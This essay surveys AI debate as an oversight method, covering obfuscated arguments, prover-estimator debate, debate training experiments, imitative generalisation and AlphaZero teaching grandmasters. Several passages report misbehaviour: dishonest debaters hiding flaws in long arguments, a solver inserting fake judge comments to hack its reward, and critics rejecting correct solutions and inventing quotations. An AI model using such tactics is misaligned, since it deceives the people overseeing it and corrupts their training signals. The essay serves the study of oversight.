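In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, then that one step inside the function is wrong, then that the step relies on the wrong version of a software library. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

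In theory, debate lets a judge with little time settle questions whose full arguments are astronomically long, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, but Barnes and Christiano hoped they could still spell out just the parts of an argument that mattered.

Barnes and Christiano tested this with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters knew physics and argued about problems involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, with one of them defending a wrong answer. To find judges who could reason but didn't know much physics, the researchers chose people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

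Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, the new rules made them state separate claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. When debaters used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment of the statement. (Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could stand in.)

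They found no debate rule that guards against obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer whose flaw neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the argument contains a mistake because its conclusion is false, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

An experienced physicist might still sense that the opponent's approach to the problem is strange. One such reason given in the discussion under the post is "I've done a bunch of physics problems", followed by a feeling that one approach gets messy and another is cleaner. The feeling may be excellent evidence, but the judge can't inspect the hundreds of problems behind it, and the other debater can claim to have solved just as many. So the honest debater has to replace the feeling with explicit claims, even though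 the feeling is the real reason for the belief.

Those explicit arguments became long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. The debaters disagreed only slightly about the individual claims, with one about 100 per cent confident and the other 96 per cent at most, so the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side. Small doubts add up, as they do in Christiano's chains of subquestions. If an argument needs 60 independent claims, a judge must be 99.8 per cent sure of each to have 90 per cent confidence in the conclusion, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

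As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. But they had not systematically shown these arguments to other experts, some of whom might have found the flaws.

### One false claim among a thousand

Formal logic shows how someone can hide a flaw on purpose. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim *F*. The statement *A* ⇒ *F* means "if *A* then *F*" and is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false.

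1. The debater picks a statement *A* that both sides think has an even chance of being true, and claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. Together these imply *F*, so one of them must be false.
2. To defend *A*, the debater picks another even-chance statement, *B*, and claims *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*.
3. To defend *A* ⇒ *F*, the debater picks a third, *C*, and claims *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) and (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*).

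Exactly one of the four claims in the last two steps is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows.

| What happens to be true | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| *A* is false and *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* and *B* are both false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* and *C* are both true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true and *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

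If the statements are independent, each of the four claims has a one in four chance of being false. The debater can split each claim again, and every level doubles the number of claims, but exactly one is still false. Ten levels give 1,024 claims. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw, ten checks that found no flaw would raise the probability that it is sound only from 50 to 50.2 per cent.

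Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. Mathematicians can show that a number isn't prime without factorising it. For example, if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal that 91 = 7 × 13.

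Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. They choose a number *X* and claim that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater has run a test like the one for 91 and knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. If they could reliably identify the false claim for any *X*, they could factorise the number by repeatedly halving the range. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof behind the honest debater's test must also contain a mistake somewhere.

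Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than finding the factors of a huge number. Failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be evidence that it has none, and the judge could refuse to accept claims about where factors lie. Barnes and Christiano worry more about the physics arguments, which, like Kempe's false proof about map colouring, have no such recognisable form.

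Checking an AI system's answer by argument is hardest when the system has learned a shortcut. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains this with a model of computation. Suppose a system reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and a person can check each step only by breaking it into 1,000 simpler ones. The full argument then has a million steps. In a debate, the system would write out its 1,000 steps, the opponent would choose a suspicious one, and the system would expand only that one. This takes 2,000 steps, but it works only if the opponent knows which of the first 1,000 is wrong. Otherwise the debaters have to expand all of them.

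One possible repair is to test whether the system can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. In the cryptography example, the opponent could privately multiply two large primes and ask whether the product has a factor below some number. The opponent knows the answer, and if the dishonest debater can't give it, the judge has no reason to trust that debater's claims about RSA-2048. The repair works only in some cases. It is hard to see how a debater would invent fair test questions about something as vague as whether an approach to a physics problem is promising.

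### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different repair in June 2025. In their prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw, only to state sensible probabilities. They call the system that answers the question Alice, the prover, and its opponent Bob, the estimator. Somewhat simplified, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
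2. Alice breaks the main claim into a few subclaims that would settle it, and says whether Bob's probability for the main claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and this determines whether the main claim holds. Alice gains points if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she said and loses points if it was off in the other direction, in proportion to the difference. Bob's score is always the reverse of hers.
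5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round. More points are at stake in each round, and in the last one human judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, and a person then judges whether the subclaim is true. Nine times out of ten it is true and she gains 0.1 points; one time out of ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying that 90 per cent is too high. If all ten subclaims are true and she knows it, she gains 0.1 points every time. Her average score therefore distinguishes an honest argument from an obfuscated one, even if nobody has found the flaw.

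Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the full protocol, Alice can win on average whatever Bob does if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument meets a condition called stability. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that can keep her from profiting, even when her argument is unstable and full of subclaims that neither side can settle. If training finds the best strategies, Alice will therefore learn to answer correctly on nearly all questions. This result holds on average, so the judge may still be wrong in any one debate.

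Bob need not work much harder than Alice, as long as each round has few subclaims. In the proof, Bob's work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Stability means that small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the main claim. If each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the main claim has at most a chance *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the favourable studies lost their majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each favourable study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20 per cent.

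An argument with ten steps that all have to be right is much less stable. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, exactly one step could be wrong every time, so the conclusion would never hold and *ρ* is 10. Training needs roughly *ρ*ᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal, where *d* is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the argument about the drug and 100,000 for the ten-step argument. Splitting each claim into ten subclaims over five rounds also produces 100,000 claims at the lowest level, so debate would do little to reduce the checking needed.

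Honest arguments may well be unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that Alice may know the right answer but have only unstable ways to argue for it, in which case the protocol rejects her. They consider this the safe choice, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They also hope that questions divide into those that depend on precise chains of reasoning, which a proof assistant such as Lean could check, and those that depend on a lot of noisy evidence. The derivation for the trough fits neither group well, because one wrong step would ruin it, but it also relies on claims about how real water behaves, which Lean can't check.

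The assumption that Alice can answer every subclaim matters even more for knowledge learned from examples. A system trained on a million similar cases may identify the right answer but be unable to determine whether each step of a human-readable argument is true. The first result then doesn't apply, and the system may lose the debate even though its answer is right.

The theory has also needed correcting, because an early version of the main theorem defined stability in a way that made the theorem false. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The acknowledgements in the corrected version of July 2026 credit the proof assistant Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier proofs.

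Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried and failed to train language models on this protocol, using questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, the prover hardly changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. But their models were tiny by 2026 standards, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a model that can't break a claim into relevant parts is a poor test of any debate protocol. Guan and Hou also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

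### What debaters learn when they train to win

Simpler debates have worked better. In July 2026 one team reported training language models on competition mathematics through debates in which a proposer solved a problem, a critic attacked the solution and a weaker model acted as judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge, which rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic called correct solutions hopelessly inadequate, and in longer debates it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and then denounced the solution in its final turn. The team presented these results as preliminary, and the main plots came from a single set of runs.

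A month later, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. The experiment used harder problems, similar to those of the AIME, and a stronger model, which played both the solver and the critic. A weaker model judged whether each final answer was correct, and its verdict set the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

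They compared debate with training in which the judge saw only the solution. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge rated the solutions more and more highly. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high reward without doing the task well. The solver started inserting fake comments from the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

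With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The gain of two points is small, but the stability is more useful because on questions without known answers, nobody could see when accuracy had peaked and stop the training there.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic's word count to get this result. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, and it invented quotations from the solution when the researchers weakened the judge. The July experiment had no word limit, which may be one reason its judge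 did worse, though the models and problems were also different.

Researchers disagree about how much the critic needs to learn. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a critic that didn't train along with the solver. But a study they cite, which imitated training by choosing the best of many attempts, found that improving the critic added little. The judge's ability also matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and mathematics. They compared it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for its answer without an opponent. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

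Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They admit that the critic's capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws are not what they had hoped for. They accept that it may lie, because once training is over they discard everything except the solver's first answer, so a user would see a solution but no debate about it. The debates would be a reason to trust the training, but the user would still have to decide whether this particular answer is right.

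One of Kenton and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closest to the problem of 2020. They used the known answers to train the critic either to say whether a solution was correct or to convince the judge of the truth. It learned to do the first accurately but improved only slowly at the second. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy. Whatever the cause, a model can learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones without learning to persuade a weaker judge, even in mathematics, where it should be easiest to point to a mistake.

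### Writing down what the model learned

Barnes and Christiano suggested a different approach, imitative generalisation, for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. The model writes down what it learned in a form that people can assess and use. Christiano first called this "learning the prior". The list of cues that researchers drew up with the neonatal nurses is a human counterpart.

The usual illustration is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. A neural network might learn that huskies look like wolves, or that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky". Both rules fit the photographs, but the second fails when someone shows the network a husky on grass. Imitative generalisation tries to choose the better rule as follows:

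1. A computer search proposes a set of notes, *z*, on how to label the photographs.
2. People judge how plausible the notes are before they see any evidence. This gives a prior probability, Prior(*z*).
3. People take the notes as true and use them to predict the label *y* of each photograph *x*. This gives a probability *P*(*y*|*x*, *z*) for the correct label.
4. The search looks for the notes with the highest total score,

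log Prior(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y*|*x*, *z*),

where the sum covers all the labelled photographs. No one could make so many judgments by hand, so other models learn to imitate the people's answers.

5. People use the winning notes to label new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs, and people give each correct label a probability of 95 per cent with either set of notes. Both sets then have a log-likelihood of −51.3. If people give the notes about wolf-like dogs a prior probability of one in a hundred and those about white pixels one in a hundred thousand, adding the log priors brings the totals to −55.9 and −62.8, so the sensible notes about dogs score higher. Evidence can also overcome a low prior. Notes that people gave a prior of only one in a trillion would score higher than both, at −47.8, if they raised the probability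 of each correct label to 98 per cent.

The last step makes this different from asking a model to explain itself. The people who label the husky on grass use the notes, so anything the model knows but left out of them doesn't affect their answer. If the method works, the result should roughly match what a person would conclude after studying all the data.

A serious objection is that people can't assign such priors. They are poor at judging the probability of even simple statements before seeing evidence, which is a large part of why they need science. Notes that captured everything a large network has learned would contain a huge number of interdependent claims, and nobody knows how to judge how plausible they are together. Under the proposal, people only have to say which of two sets of notes is more plausible, which is easier but doesn't remove the problem. A physicist in 1890 would probably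 have ranked quantum mechanics below many false theories. Good data could correct that ranking, as the arithmetic shows, but the prior decides between rules that fit the data equally well, such as the two about huskies. People have good priors about dogs and snow but much worse ones about how proteins fold.

Writing the notes may also be impossible. People recognise dogs largely by unconscious pattern matching, and a list of features can make an expert less accurate, as in the study of skin diseases. A neural network could serve as the notes, with labels that explain what its parts detect, but then people would have to check the labels. If the notes are very long, people will need AI systems to find the relevant passages and argue about what they imply, which brings back the risk of obfuscated arguments. Barnes described the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

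### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves

People can also acquire a machine's intuition from examples, as they acquire their own. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with the chess program AlphaZero. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and teach them to four top grandmasters, including former world champions.

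AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and looked for directions that explained why AlphaZero preferred one plan to another. They favoured directions that used as few of the numbers as possible, so that each would capture a single idea. They kept an idea only if another AI program could learn it and use it to choose better moves, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

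The researchers then picked positions that showed each idea clearly and gave them to the grandmasters as puzzles. In one, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers relied on the grandmasters to work out the pattern from the positions and AlphaZero's moves, and didn't try to put the ideas into words.

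All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in ways that break usual human principles, perhaps because it never learned which ideas are supposed to go with which positions.

Four people are a very small sample, and these four were unusually well equipped to learn. An amateur might see nothing in the same positions. At least some of the improvement may also have a simpler explanation, which is that after seeing several surprising solutions, a grandmaster learns to distrust the obvious move in this kind of puzzle without grasping the particular idea behind it. Players who score better on such puzzles may also fail to recognise the right moment for the idea in a game, when nobody has told them that there is something to find.

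The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, so it would also rise if the grandmasters had picked up one of its mistakes. This is unlikely for most positions because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but Schut and colleagues mention research suggesting that deliberately altered positions can mislead it. Chess players can test a new idea in games and with other programs. Schut and colleagues hope that doctors will one day learn from diagnostic systems, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. Those doctors would still need to follow up patients to find out whether the system's diagnoses and their own were right.
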